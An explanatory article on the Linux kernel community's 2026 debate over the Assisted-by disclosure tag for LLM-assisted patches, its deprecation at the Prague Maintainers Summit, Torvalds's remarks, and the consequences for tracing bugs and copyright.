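Christian Brauner proposed on July 1 that the tag no longer name the model. A day later the filesystem developer Jeff Layton posted a patch to drop the requirement altogether. He repeated the complaint about free advertising, and added that not everyone followed the rule and that nobody had made clear why the project wanted the information.

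Greg Kroah-Hartman disagreed, and wanted to get people to follow the rule if they were not doing so. In an exchange that Lorenzo Stoakes quoted, he wrote that he did not care about the advertising and told people to "make up a name", because all he wanted was a "signal" that someone had used an LLM. Other reviewers in the same thread said they used the information to decide how to review a patch and how urgently. One of them did not need a tag, as long as the patch arrived with the information in readable form. Someone then suggested putting it in the cover letter.

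David Hildenbrand said the tag was of little use in his daily work. He could not tell from a missing tag whether an LLM had helped, partly because some subsystems seemed to discourage the tag and the documentation said only that people "should" add it. When the tag was present, he still did not know how the LLM had helped. He was replying to a developer who thought the tag at least allowed a conversation with honest contributors and gave maintainers a rule to cite to the others. Stoakes had wanted a written rule for the same reason in January.

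Enforcement was the harder problem. A participant in the thread on Brauner's proposal pointed out that contributors can deny having used an LLM, and that even many obvious signs of it in a patch don't prove they did. The participant believed this had already happened in memory management.

On July 22 Corbet reposted Brauner's change, but was nervous about applying it because he did not think it was his role to set such a policy. Konstantin Ryabitsev replied with a fuller format he had been trying, `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`, which shows reviewers what the LLM did without naming a product. This format would have addressed Hildenbrand's second complaint, and an AI agent could add it automatically. Ryabitsev did not ask to include it in that version of the rules, and it would not have solved the problem of people leaving the tag out.

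### The decision in Prague

About 30 kernel developers met in Prague on October 8, 2026, for the invitation-only Maintainers Summit. They agreed to deprecate the Assisted-by tag, meaning the project would stop asking for it. The next day, Sasha Levin, who had written the document that introduced the tag, posted a patch to remove the requirement.

According to Linux Stans, which gives the fullest account of the reasons, some contributors had never read the rule. Others knew about it but did not disclose their AI use, partly because they feared a backlash against people who use LLMs. Few maintainers were asking contributors about AI. Corbet told the meeting that the project should enforce the requirement or drop it. Torvalds thought many people were ashamed to admit using AI, and worried that a compulsory tag might scare them away from it entirely.

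Khan still found the tag useful, but most of the others no longer did. Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly suggested a Not-assisted-by tag instead. Arnd Bergmann said this would be useful for deciding whom to spend time helping. His reasoning resembles that of Zig's developers, who would rather spend review time on a person who is learning. A Not-assisted-by tag would also be less ambiguous in one way, because the author would have to make a definite claim, though people could still lie.

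LWN reported that maintainers "still want to know about how a patch was created". Developers at the meeting suggested that contributors put this in the cover letter, which is close to what Ryabitsev had proposed in 2025. Reviewers would see the disclosure when they need it, and the mailing list's public archive would keep it. But a cover letter does not normally become part of the commits, so anyone searching the kernel's history for AI-assisted patches would have to go back to the emails.

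Levin's patch also removes support for the tag from checkpatch.pl, a script that checks patches for common mistakes. The patch leaves the separate document on tool-generated content unchanged, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Contributors remain fully responsible for what they submit and must still sign off on it. Kroah-Hartman, who had defended the tag in July, now supported removing it.

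Headlines announcing that people could now submit AI-generated code without declaring it were therefore both overstated and premature. Posch wrote on October 15 that the maintainers had decided to drop the requirement and that the change seemed certain to proceed, but a day later Linuxiac stressed that nobody had merged the patch yet. On October 26, SecurityLab's *Linux перестанет спрашивать, писал ли код ИИ* (2026) still used the future tense in its headline, which translates as "Linux will stop asking whether AI wrote the code".

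### Torvalds's answer to Pinchart

The discussion of Levin's patch grew to more than 50 emails. Laurent Pinchart opposed the removal. According to OpenNET's *Линус Торвальдс раскритиковал предвзятое отношение к AI-инструментам* (2026), he accepted that the project could not make everyone declare their use of AI, because some developers would always cheat, but thought it should still put its expectations in writing and make clear what was acceptable.

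Torvalds replied on October 13 that this came from personal hang-ups and had nothing to do with expectations. He said he did not understand the "idiotic concept" of telling people not to use AI for a particular job. By that logic, he wrote, the project should also forbid compilers, since a developer who cannot write assembly code (the processor's instructions in readable form) supposedly does not understand what the computer is doing. He added that it should also forbid text editors for commit messages and accept only people who can type a good message without correcting mistakes.

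He then asked, "Do you not see how UTTERLY STUPID those kinds of rules would be?" The website XDA Developers reported this as Torvalds calling a ban on AI "utterly stupid". That is a fair summary of his opinion, but he applied the phrase to a whole class of rules against tools, including the two he had just made up. He said he expected people to do their best and understand what they were doing, and ended by saying that the people he respects do not "shy away from using new and interesting tools".

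The comparison works against anyone who treats AI use as proof of incompetence, but it is a much weaker argument against disclosure. A disclosure rule does not stop people from using a tool, though Torvalds had some reason to answer as he did if Pinchart also wanted rules about which uses were acceptable. Compilers are also so dependable that reviewers rarely need to look at the assembly code they produce, whereas the kernel's rules require a person to review everything an LLM writes. Several maintainers wanted to know about AI use for that practical reason, including Kroah-Hartman, who had no objection to LLMs as such.

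Pinchart's main point also fits Torvalds's remark in January that documentation is for "good actors". The better argument for dropping the rule was that it had stopped working for honest people too, because some had never read it and at least one maintainer was deleting the tags of those who complied.

### What the project loses without the tag

One of LPAR's two objections is that when serious defects turn up, nobody will easily be able to tell whether LLM-generated code caused them. Kees Cook and Steven Rostedt had wanted a permanent record for much the same purpose in 2025. But the shortened tag no longer named the model, so Cook could not have used it to find every patch that a particular tool had produced. Comparing bugs in tagged and untagged commits would also have given badly distorted results, because so much of the untagged work was AI-assisted.

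The other objection is about copyright. The US Copyright Office tells people who register a work containing AI-generated material to claim only the parts that humans wrote. LPAR concludes that if nobody can tell which parts those are, nobody can claim copyright in the kernel in the United States, and companies will be able to ignore the GPL.

This overstates the danger, because most of the kernel dates from before LLMs could write usable code, and its authors still own the copyright in what they wrote. A company that shipped a closed version of the whole kernel would be copying that code too. The problem is more realistic if a company takes only a new driver, whose author might have to show which parts a person created. Even then, the tag would have been poor evidence, because it applied to a whole patch rather than to particular lines. An author who keeps a record of the work, as the Software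 Freedom Conservancy recommends, would have better evidence.

Dropping the tag moves the kernel away from the Conservancy's advice that projects keep machine-readable disclosures in their history. It also leaves less for outsiders to count. The figures from DeVault and LWN were incomplete, but anyone could reproduce them with a simple search.

### AI-written fixes in November

By early November, while developers were testing 7.4, Torvalds was crediting AI with much of the work. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*, published on November 10, reports that he thought the surge of AI bug reports might be settling down, because the BPF subsystem had received more AI-written fixes than AI bug reports.

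More fixes than reports would be an improvement on the spring flood of reports, but the surplus can have several causes. If reporters send a patch with every bug, the numbers of fixes and reports will be about equal. Fixes will outnumber reports if developers also use LLMs to find bugs in their own code and repair them without reporting them first, or if they are clearing a backlog from earlier months. Someone may also split one repair into three patches. The counts don't show how many of the bugs mattered. Low-priority fixes, which Jakub Kicinski had already noticed in networking, still take up reviewers' time.

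BPF may also be ahead of the rest of the kernel in using AI review. Its developers had relied on AI reviews since 2025, with prompts adjusted for their subsystem. An old driver with no users, such as vme_user, is unlikely to get that much attention.
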